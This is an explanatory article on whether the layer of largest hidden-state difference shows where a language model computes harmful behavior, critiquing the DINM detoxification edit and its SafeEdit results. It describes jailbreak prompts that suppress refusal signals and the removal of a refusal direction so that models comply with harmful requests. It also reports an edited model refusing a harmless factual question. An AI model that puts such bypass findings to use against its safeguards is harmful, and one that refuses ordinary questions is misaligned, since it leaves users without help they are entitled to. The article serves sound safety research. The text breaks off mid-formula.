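# Does the largest difference in hidden states show where a language model computes harmful behavior?

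## What does it mean to say where a behavior is computed?

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that release one usually train it to refuse harmful requests, but with the right prompt many models will still write malware or hate speech. Someone who wants to stop a particular model from doing this could retrain all of it, but that may be very expensive or damage its other abilities. If they change only a small part instead, they have to choose which part.

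Researchers use the word localization for any procedure that assigns a behavior to particular parts of a model. One such method, DINM, compares the model's internal states on a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, then edits the layer where they differ most. That layer may produce the harmful text, or another part of the model may cause the layer's states to differ whenever harmful text is about to be produced.

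### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses a model that is small by present standards, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

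Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, bringing information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so the hidden state is a running sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. In slightly simplified notation, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

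$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers between blocks. A great deal follows from this sum. If layer 10 adds something to the hidden state, it is still there after layer 11 and after layer 25, unless a later layer happens to cancel it. A hidden state at layer 25 therefore reflects the work of 25 layers, and inspecting it does not tell you which of them did what.

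A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations, which include hidden states, are the numbers it computes for each input. Editing the weights affects every later conversation, while changing an activation affects only one run.

Hidden states come without labels, so researchers interpret them by comparing two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. They run the model on both sets, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed its direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.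 The best-known example is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) took from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during a run to see whether the output shifts.

Three other interventions are common. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying values from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Ablation removes a part of the model, or sets its output to zero, to see what stops working. It is less precise than patching because the zeroed values may have held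 several kinds of information. Knowledge editing changes a small part of a trained model's weights to alter one fact or behavior. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix so that the model completes a factual sentence with a new, false answer.

### Four questions in one

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, an attention head in layer 10 adds a signal to the hidden state whenever a request is harmful. An MLP block in layer 20 responds to that signal by adding a second one, which makes a refusal the most likely reply. The question of where this model computes its refusal can mean four things, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

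Someone who asks where a behavior is computed may want to know where harmful and harmless requests can be told apart. In the invented model, that is everywhere from layer 10 to layer 32, and the difference may well be largest near the end, where both signals have accumulated. Researchers study this question by observation, either comparing hidden states or training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show the limits of such evidence. If the hidden states at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier may be driving both the hidden state and the reply. Examining the probe more closely doesn't settle the matter either. In *Decodability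 is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for truthfulness and found that the features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones the model uses.

A second question is where the information is carried, meaning which hidden states hold it in a form that later parts of the model use. In the invented model, the harm signal matters between layers 10 and 20. After that it is still readable, but nothing depends on it. Activation patching tests this by changing a hidden state's value and checking whether the output changes. Probing and patching can give different answers in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for a counting task in vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens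 no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. This shows that the mismatch can occur, but counting in image models differs so much from producing harmful text that the result is little evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

"Where" can also refer to the part that writes the information, which is the head in layer 10 for harm and the MLP block in layer 20 for refusal. A part is a causal locus if its own computation determines whether the behavior occurs, and this is what most people mean by "where". Patching a whole hidden state cannot identify the causal locus, because that state contains everything the earlier layers added. Even patching a single head can mislead, because the head may only gather or amplify a signal from earlier in the model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues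 (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by patching weights instead. They take a base model and a copy trained further to follow instructions, replace the weights of one head or one MLP neuron in the base model with those from the trained copy, and keep the input fixed. They then measure how much of the gap between the two models' internal states the replacement closes. For instruction following, the parts that looked like sources were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed what those parts had supplied. The method needs a matched pair of models and tests only the differences between them, so it cannot locate the source of an ability that both already had.

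The person with the harmful model may only want to know where a change works best. A method's edit site is the part of the model it changes. In the invented model, one could strengthen refusal at layer 20, but one could also add something at layer 25, which had no role in the original computation. Finding the best site requires trying edits at many sites and comparing the results. Hase and colleagues did this for facts and found that a causal test of where a fact is stored was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Wang and Veitch found that well-optimized edits at randomly chosen attention heads could make a model as truthful as edits at heads selected with a probe.

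DINM's rule treats the place where two cases can be told apart as the place to make a change, skipping the two causal questions in between. Such leaps are common. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They attributed much of this to unsettled vocabulary, since one reader may take a verb such as "encodes" to mean a correlation and another may take it to mean a mechanism.

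### Three behaviors that go by the name of safety

The word "behavior" needs the same care. A safe model might be one that recognizes harm, one that refuses, or one that cannot produce harmful text, and these are different abilities with at least partly different machinery. ("Recognizes" here means only that the model's internal states, or its answers when asked, separate harmful from harmless in a consistent way.)

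*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recognizing harm from refusing by comparing hidden states at two token positions. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model went on to accept still fell among the harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, hidden states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers tested the difference by appending a question to the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction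 generally left it at "No". This intervention is better evidence than the grouping alone that the two directions play different roles.

Chua and colleagues measured both signals during successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. At layer 27, near the end of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attack that gives the model a persona left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that rewords the request did the reverse, and one that disguises it as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its reply, the harm signal came back, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the code disguise. So a model can represent a text as harmful while producing it. The choice of layer matters a good deal, though. At layer 12 of the same model, the harm and refusal directions were so entangled that they looked like a single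 direction.

Models seem to vary in how much of their information about harm affects refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3. The refusal rate on the test prompts dropped from 0.25 to zero, while the score for moral judgment barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). Refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow harm signal and made little use of the model's broader moral content, whereas refusal in a Llama model did draw on that broader content.

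Production matters most to someone who wants to stop harmful text, but until recently researchers had studied it least. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set to zero a very small set of weights that supported harmful replies. The models lost much of their ability to write such replies, even when the researchers blocked refusal, but they could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Damaging the models' ability to refuse did not impair their ability to produce harmful text.

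Hidden states can be compared across responses or across prompts, but neither comparison isolates the production of harmful text. An output contrast compares a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, so the harmfulness of the request cannot explain the difference. However, the safe response is often a refusal, and then the two runs differ in whether the model is refusing, in what it is writing, and in wording and style. A prompt contrast compares harmful with harmless prompts, so the request differs, and usually whether the model refuses does too.

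### Necessity and sufficiency

Causal tests check either whether a part is necessary for a behavior or whether it is sufficient. Suppose two lamps on one fuse light a room. Removing the fuse darkens the room, so the fuse is necessary for the light, but it isn't sufficient because it produces no light without a lamp. Either lamp is sufficient while the fuse is in place, but neither is necessary, because the room stays lit when one is unplugged. A search for the source of the light that removed one part at a time would therefore find the fuse and miss both lamps.

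Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in activation patching. Researchers can copy values from an intact run into a corrupted one to find which are sufficient to restore a behavior, or copy corrupted values into an intact run to find which are necessary to maintain it. If the behavior needs two parts together, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking one has no visible effect. Real models contain both arrangements. For example, backup attention heads take over when the usual head fails, so ablating a part can have little visible effect even when the model normally relies on it.

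"Sufficient" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, patching a part restores the behavior while the rest of the model is still running. In the stronger sense, the part produces the behavior alone, which hardly any part of a language model can do. Orgad and colleagues note that removing their harmful-text weights impairs the behavior, but zeroing everything except those weights leaves no working model.

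Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made chat models comply with harmful instructions that they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is very strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. But they removed the direction at every layer and token position, so the removal experiment does not show which layer produced it.

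## How does editing at the layer of largest difference work, and what did its tests show?

In 2024, researchers used knowledge editing mostly to change facts, and their methods usually chose where to edit from the subject of a sentence, such as "The Colosseum" in a statement about its location. A jailbreak prompt often has no such subject, because the harmful request sits inside several sentences of role-play. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing where to edit by comparing the model's hidden states on whole responses. The method is called Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), after a technique for monitoring a patient's nervous system during surgery. The paper uses "toxic" for any unsafe text, including polite instructions for a crime.

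### From one example to an edited matrix

DINM needs a single example with an attack prompt, an unsafe response and a safe response. In one example, the attack prompt describes a villain's underground headquarters, includes the question "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" and ends with "Step 1, I will", so that the natural continuation is a list of instructions. The unsafe response continues the list. The safe response opens with an apology and explains that selling stolen art is illegal.

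The method begins by choosing a layer. It runs the model on both responses, records the hidden states after each layer, and measures how far apart they are. This distance is the layer's divergence score, and DINM takes the layer where it is highest:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{1 \le \ell \le L} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \right\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In a toy model whose hidden states have two numbers each, the safe and unsafe states might differ by (1, 0) after layer 1, by (3, 4) after layer 2 and by (2, 2) after layer 3. The scores would be 1, 5 and about 2.8, so DINM would edit layer 2. Wang and colleagues call the selected layer the "toxic layer".

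Each token in a response has its own hidden state, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which positions they compare or how they line up two responses of different lengths. The choice could matter a good deal, since the hidden states at the last word of a refusal and the last word of a list of instructions may differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

The responses also came from models other than the one DINM edits. GPT-4 wrote the safe ones, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote the unsafe ones. The comparison can still be informative, because a transformer does the same computation on a text whether it is reading the text or writing it. But it shows how the edited model processes another model's harmful text, which may be quite unlike anything it would have written.

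After using the divergence score to choose a layer, DINM edits one matrix in that layer's MLP block. The block contains two main matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them, and DINM changes the second, which produces the block's output. Wang and colleagues justify this choice by citing earlier research on how MLP blocks store and release knowledge. They report no comparison with the attention heads in the same layer, so their choice of matrix is based on an assumption.

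Ten steps of gradient descent then adjust this matrix while every other weight stays frozen. Each step reduces a total loss of $0.1\,\mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_c$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\log P_{W_t}\big(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid [X; S]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{W_t}(\cdot \mid [q; S]) \,\Big\Vert\, P_{W_0}(\cdot \mid [q; S])\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the attack prompt, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ the safe response, $q$ an ordinary request, and $S$ fixed text that DINM appends to every request. $W_0$ denotes the original weights and $W_t$ the weights after $t$ steps. The edit loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ falls as the safe response becomes more probable. The constraint $\mathcal{L}_c$ is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It grows if the model starts to answer the ordinary request differently.

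The method uses the unsafe response to help choose the layer, but not in either loss. The tuning therefore trains the model to refuse, and penalizes harmful text only by making the refusal more likely in its place. Since refusing and producing harmful text depend on at least partly different mechanisms, a model could learn to refuse and keep its full ability to write the harmful text.

The added text $S$ reads "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer", followed by a request for the right response. After the edit, $S$ stays at the end of every request the model receives.

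### The benchmark and the main results

To test DINM, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. GPT-4 generated 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, which include offensive language, bias, illegal activity and invasion of privacy. The researchers also collected 48 attack prompts, most of which use role-play. Their test set pairs 10 questions from each category with each of 15 attack prompts, for a total of 1,350 cases.

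For each case, the researchers edited the original model on one example and tested it immediately. They repeated the same attack, then tried four variations: the question without an attack prompt, the question in a different attack prompt, a different question in the same attack prompt, and a new question in a new attack prompt. A small language model, fine-tuned on hand-labeled responses, classified each reply as safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy. The average over the four variations measures generalized defense, since the edit never used those exact inputs.

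The researchers edited two open models with about 7 billion weights each, basing each edit on a single example. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, generalized defense was 43.51% before the edit and 86.74% after it. Mistral-7B-v0.1 improved even more, starting at 47.30% and reaching 96.84%. The gain was largest in the hardest case, when both the question and the attack prompt were new. LLaMA's share of safe replies there rose from 21.15% to 77.54%.

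These results are for the whole method, including the suffix, so Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. The averages below cover all five tests, including the original attack, so they differ slightly from the generalized-defense figures.

| Setup | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.70 | 46.10 |
| Suffix only, no edit | 64.75 | 71.64 |
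| Edit only, no suffix | 81.74 | 80.33 |
| Suffix, with edit at a random layer | 80.26 | 67.88 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 96.55 |

The suffix alone, without any weight edits, achieved about half of the total improvement on both models. Adding it to an already edited model gained less, 7 of the total 45 points on LLaMA and 16 of 50 on Mistral. The effects of the edit and the suffix partly overlap, so no single percentage describes what either contributes. Removing the KL constraint raised average defense by about one point on both models and hardly changed general abilities.

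The benchmark also included FT-L, an older method that tunes the MLP block of one layer. The choice of layer comes from research on facts that used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores intact values in a run with a corrupted input. On LLaMA, FT-L's generalized defense averaged 74.04%. DINM without the suffix, whose layer is chosen using examples of harmful text, did only slightly better on the same four tests, averaging 77.72%. The gap was much wider on Mistral, where DINM without the suffix averaged 75.65% and FT-L averaged 57.38%.

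### Nearly the same layer every time

DINM chooses a layer separately for each example, but the choice hardly varied. Both models have 32 layers. In Mistral, the divergence score was highest at the last layer in all 1,350 test cases, so always editing that layer would have given the same results. In LLaMA, it was highest at layer 29 in 1,147 cases, at layer 30 in 182 and at layer 32 in 21.

The largest difference can be expected to fall in a late layer whatever the behavior is, because the hidden state is a running sum and differences tend to build up from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as information about harm. They say that many kinds of harmful input trigger toxicity in the same region of the model.

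They support this with a second result, that an edit based on one category of harm also protected the model against the others. After such an edit, LLaMA gave safe replies to between 73% and 83% of attacks from each of the other eight categories, and Mistral to at least 95%. All of these attacks had worked on the original models. On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues point out that the edits transferred better in Mistral, where the toxic layer never changed, and they read this as further support for a shared region.

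Two models are too few to establish that connection, and transfer has a simpler explanation. Every edit, whatever the category, trains the model to apologize, and the same suffix follows every request. If the model just becomes more inclined to refuse, the effect will carry over from offensive language to fraud wherever in the network each kind of text comes from. The edited Mistral did refuse some harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, it usually apologized and said that it had no opinions or biases. The researchers describe this as overfitting to the edited example.

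### Does it matter which layer DINM edits?

In the most direct test of the selection rule, Wang and colleagues chose a layer at random instead. Average defense fell by 8.33 points on LLaMA and 28.67 points on Mistral, and they concluded that finding the toxic region plays a significant role.

The Mistral result comes from one layer. In an appendix, the researchers report separate edits at layers 1, 15 and 31, and the numbers for layer 1 are identical to those for the "random" layer, including the scores for fluency and summarization. The random layer was therefore layer 1, the farthest from layer 32. The drop would have been 20 points with layer 15 or 19 points with layer 31.

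The next table compares these edits with the suffix alone. The fluency score depends on how varied a reply's wording is, so repetition lowers it.

| Edited layer in Mistral | Average defense | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None (suffix only) | 71.64 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 67.88 | 5.31 |
| 15 | 76.73 | 5.90 |
| 31 | 77.57 | 5.05 |
| 32 | 96.55 | 4.58 |

Editing layer 1 was worse than not editing at all. Editing layer 15 or 31 improved on the suffix by only five or six points, while editing layer 32, Mistral's last, improved on it by 25. This is good evidence that, with these settings, the last layer was a much better place to edit than the other three.

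Wang and colleagues go further and say that edits work better the closer they are to the real toxic layer. The averages rise in that order, but very unevenly. Moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 raised the average by less than one point, while moving it from layer 31 to layer 32 raised it by 19. On the attack used in the edit, editing layer 15 worked better than editing layer 31 (80.75 against 75.59). If harmful text came from a region near the end of the model, an edit at layer 31 should have worked nearly as well as one at layer 32.

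The jump at the end suggests that the last layer is unusual. Its output feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so the edit may work better there because no later layer can weaken or counteract it. Another possibility is that Mistral's learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, suited layer 32 but was too small for the other layers. The rate was $10^{-5}$, fifty times smaller than LLaMA's. Under either explanation, the last layer could be a good place to edit even if harmful text originated much earlier.

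Layer 32 also had the lowest fluency of the four layers, so some of its advantage may come from replies that the classifier labeled safe because they had little content. A fairer comparison would have counted repetitive replies as failures at every layer.

The evidence is weaker for LLaMA. The researchers do not say which layer they drew at random, and editing it still raised average defense to 80.26, about two-thirds of the way from the suffix alone to full DINM. Other choices had effects of similar size. On the four generalization tests, using the random layer lowered LLaMA's score by 10.8 points, while the score changed by 8.4 points depending on whether the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length came before or after the text during tuning. On a separate test set, editing LLaMA with three different examples gave average scores of 84.32, 87.53 and 92.84. With this much variation,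 testing one random layer isn't enough to show that the rule finds the best layer to edit in LLaMA, or even an unusually good one. Showing that would require editing every layer, with a suitable learning rate for each, and checking whether layers with higher divergence scores also give better results.

### Erasing harm or avoiding it

Earlier work had suggested that standard safety training leaves the parts of a model that produce harmful behavior intact and only bypasses them. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the DINM edit removes those parts.

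To measure toxicity in the weights, they trained a probe to recognize toxic online comments from the last layer's hidden states. The probe is a vector, so they could use cosine similarity to measure how closely its direction matched that of each column of the edited matrix. They took greater similarity to mean greater toxicity. They also measured how much the activations entering the matrix had changed.

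In Mistral, two common methods that retrain a model on example responses left the measured toxicity of the matrix almost unchanged but shifted the activations entering it. DINM reduced the toxicity by 2.72% and did not shift the activations. The researchers concluded that the other methods bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it.

We learn little from the zero because it follows from the method's design. DINM changes a single matrix and freezes everything before it, so the same prompt must produce the same activations at that point. The 2.72% fall is hard to reconcile with the edited model resisting 96.84% of attacks. If the matrix had been the source of Mistral's harmful text and the edit had worked by erasing that source, we would expect a larger fall.

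The erasure account could still be right, because a small average can hide large changes in a few columns, and small changes to weights sometimes have large effects on output. The probe may also have been poorly suited to these responses, since it was trained on online comments and many of SafeEdit's unsafe responses are polite instructions for breaking the law. But in that case, the 2.72% can't support the claim of erasure either. The loss function suggests a simpler explanation, that the edit made refusals more likely. Wang and colleagues call their mechanism hypothetical.

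### Safe because it says nothing

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues found that models edited with DINM often repeated sentences, and they listed this as a limitation. The average fluency score fell from 6.66 to 5.28 on LLaMA and from 5.34 to 4.58 on Mistral. In their example about stolen art, the edited Mistral stated three times in a row that selling or buying such items was illegal and could have severe consequences. This reply was reasonably counted as safe because it declined to help.

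Two years later, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that the problem could be far more serious. They introduced the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where a model's outputs count as safe only because the model has stopped producing meaningful text. In one example, the model just repeats the word "Car". That reply contains nothing unsafe for a classifier to flag, so a benchmark that counts only unsafe replies records it as a success.

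They applied DINM to six models using 50 attacks from SafeEdit, and added a simple detector for severe repetition. It flags a reply if one token dominates it, if repeated phrases fill most of it, or if it ends in a loop. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and ten steps, unsafe replies nearly disappeared. Most of the models, however, had degenerated badly:

- Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition.
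- Qwen2-7B was the only one of the six that gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration.
- The other two models were Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The learning rate in this test was fifty times the one Wang and colleagues had used for Mistral, so the model's collapse does not show that the outputs behind their 96.84% were mostly gibberish. If they had been, though, this test shows that a classifier would have missed it.

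Dong and colleagues then varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ and between 1 and 15 steps. For Mistral, high learning rates removed nearly all unsafe replies but made the output highly repetitive. Low learning rates reduced unsafe replies gradually and increased repetition somewhat, but the improvement leveled off before the model became reliably safe. The other models showed the same trade-off, except Qwen2-7B. When the researchers counted unsafe and repetitive replies equally as failures, the best setting for Mistral was a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with two steps.

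The method also worked less reliably when edits accumulated. SafeEdit resets the model after each edit, but someone protecting a real model would want to keep the edits and add more. Dong and colleagues edited each model on ten attacks in succession and tested it on all ten after every edit. Only Llama2-7B improved steadily. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. In Ministral-8B, the edits interfered with each other and unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

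Single edits did work on Qwen2-7B, though. In a test with 100 attacks in English, unsafe replies fell from 84 to 7 according to the automatic classifier, and from 88 to 3 according to human annotators. An edit made in English also protected the model against the same attacks in Chinese, where annotators found 2 unsafe replies, down from 90. So pseudo-detoxification does not explain all of DINM's effect, and it remains unclear why the edit did so little damage to this one model.

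Editing can also damage a model's answers to harmless requests, which the main SafeEdit scores hardly cover. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions before and after editing, scoring their similarity out of 100. After DINM, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 3.92 and LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 13.55. The fluency of Llama3's answers to harmless requests fell from 7.89 to 1.20, even though its generalized defense of 99.40% was one of DINM's best results by the original measure. Lu and colleagues were testing a rival method, but their result is consistent with the near-total repetition that Dong and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

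### What later methods did with the rule

Researchers who built on DINM mostly tried to make it more precise or less damaging, and they disagreed about how to choose a layer. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, kept DINM's rule as a first step. They criticized DINM for assigning one toxic layer to a whole response, since the relevant layer might change from token to token. Their method adjusts the model's next-token probabilities during generation without changing its weights.

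DSCD takes the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers as well. It starts from the toxic layer that DINM's rule selects. For each new token, it finds the layer whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's and calls this the safety layer. This choice also relies on a largest difference, but between two layers of one run. DSCD then combines both layers' predictions with those of a third layer, meant to capture factual errors, to estimate what a toxic continuation would look like, and steers the output away from it.

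A faster version of DSCD fixes the toxic layer in advance, using the layer the rule selected most often for that model, and considers fewer candidates for the other layers. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, average defense was 62.12% for the faster version and 65.93% for the full one, compared with 57.52% for the unmodified model. On a variant of the model without safety training, the faster version scored 49.71% and the full one 50.86%. Choosing a toxic layer for each input therefore added at most a few points, as one might expect when the rule nearly always selects the same layer. In the same comparison, DINM scored 95.20% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

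Lu and colleagues proposed ToxEdit, which works at the layer where the model best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than the layer DINM uses, where two responses differ most. To find this layer, they ran the model on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, trained a classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds apart using the hidden state of the last prompt token, and chose the layer where the classifier was most accurate.

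The edit resembles DINM's, but ToxEdit applies it to a copy of the second MLP matrix and keeps the original. The model uses the edited copy when the classifier flags a prompt as harmful and the original otherwise. Generalized defense was about 98% on all three models that Lu and colleagues tested, and the similarity score on harmless requests was about 95 or higher.

Most of ToxEdit's benefit seems to come from this switch, which prevents damage to harmless answers by using the edit only when harm has already been detected. When the researchers removed the switch and sent every prompt through the edited matrix, Llama3's defense rose slightly, from 98.55% to 99.29%, but its similarity score on harmless requests fell from 95.36 to 6.71. Without the switch, the edit damaged harmless answers about as much as DINM's did, even at a layer chosen for separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

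A third approach, LED, comes from *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), which reports that several layers critical to safety are among the early ones. LED retrains these layers and some others, using safe responses decoded from layers it identifies as toxic. It effectively defended Llama2 and Mistral models against jailbreaks while preserving their performance on harmless prompts. DINM, by contrast, had improved the defenses of models from the same two families by changing a matrix in one of the last four layers.

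## What does a large difference in hidden states measure?

In DINM's tests, the hidden states of the safe and unsafe responses were always farthest apart in one of the last four layers. This is largely because a hidden state is a running sum, so the difference between two hidden states includes every earlier difference.

### Differences add up

Let $\delta_k$ be what layer $k$ adds in the safe run minus what it adds in the unsafe run, and let $\delta_0$ be the difference between the two starting vectors. Subtracting one running sum from the other gives

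$$D_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} \delta_k$$

The divergence score is the length of $D_\ell$. Squaring it separates what layer $\ell$ contributed from what it inherited:

$$\lVert D_\ell \rVert^2 = \lVert D_{\ell-1} \rVert^2 + 2\, D_{\ell-1} \cdot \delta_\ell + \lVert \delta_\ell \rVert^2$$

The first term is the square of the previous layer's score and does not depend on layer $\ell$. The last term is never negative. The score can therefore fall only if the middle term is negative, which happens when the layer's contribution opposes the existing difference.

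In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the middle term is close to zero. If the starting vectors were the same and each of 32 layers added an unrelated difference of length 1, the score after layer $\ell$ would be about $\sqrt{\ell}$, which is 4 at layer 16 and 5.7 at layer 32. DINM's rule would pick the last layer even though every layer contributed equally.

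Layers in real models do not contribute equally, and the imbalance further favors late layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) applies the same square-root calculation to the hidden state itself. The hidden state is a sum that grows longer over many layers, so a later layer must add a longer vector than an early layer to influence it as much.

### Hidden states grow with depth

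In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that hidden states in GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, grew in length by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. They suspect that this growth helps the model replace old information. A transformer rescales the hidden state before each block processes it, which makes it hard for a layer to subtract an earlier vector exactly but easy to outweigh it with a larger one. Heimersheim and Turner also found exceptions, including some models whose hidden states shrank over part of their depth.

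Hidden states can grow much more in newer models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes increases of several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. The growth isn't always steady. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports that hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew quickly in the early layers, leveled off in the middle and grew sharply again near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an abrupt late jump in a model with 2 billion weights, where the typical length of a hidden state went from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24.

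The last few layers also stand out when their additions are measured relative to the hidden state they add to. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of these additions dropped sharply near the middle of the model and stayed low until the last few layers.

Hidden states from two runs can grow longer without moving farther apart, since both could grow in the same direction. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) measured the difference itself in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave Gemma-3-12B, a model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The average difference between the hidden states at the last token grew from 0 to about 1,200 across the layers, and was largest at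 the next-to-last layer.

Yet the model approved both groups equally often and with equal confidence. DINM's rule would have selected the next-to-last layer for these pairs as the source of a difference in behavior that did not exist.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model at each layer with that layer's average difference. This changed the model's decisions only in the middle layers. When they added the differences from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24 instead, they reversed nearly all of the decisions they targeted, although steering in the opposite direction had little effect. The late hidden states still contained information that could affect a decision, but the model no longer used it at that depth.

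A large difference can have little effect because the model rescales the hidden state before each block. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block's computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length, so one number in the hidden state can become very large without changing much of the later computation.

### Two responses to one prompt

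DINM's output contrast has a limitation that no adjustment for size can fix. When a language model processes a token, it uses only that token and the ones before it. If two runs share a prompt of $n$ tokens, their hidden states are therefore identical at every layer for all $n$ of them:

$$h_{\ell,i}^{\text{safe}} = h_{\ell,i}^{\text{unsafe}} \qquad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every position } i \le n$$

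That includes position $n$, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. In one SafeEdit attack prompt, the user asks how to counterfeit money and ends with "Step 1, I will". From the hidden state there, the model gives some probability to an apology and some to a list of instructions, but this hidden state is the same in both runs. The runs diverge only once the researchers supply different words. The divergence score therefore compares how the model processes two finished texts, and contains no information about what made it comply or refuse.

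The score could still reflect part of how a model produces harmful text. A model predicts each token after the first in a reply from hidden states within the reply, so a layer that helps it continue a list of criminal instructions might contribute to the difference. But everything else that distinguishes an apology from a list also contributes, including vocabulary, grammar and formatting.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, work this out for a simple case in which the two responses are "Yes" and "No". The shared prompt cancels, and the difference for example $i$ is

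$$\delta^i = \pm t + b^i$$

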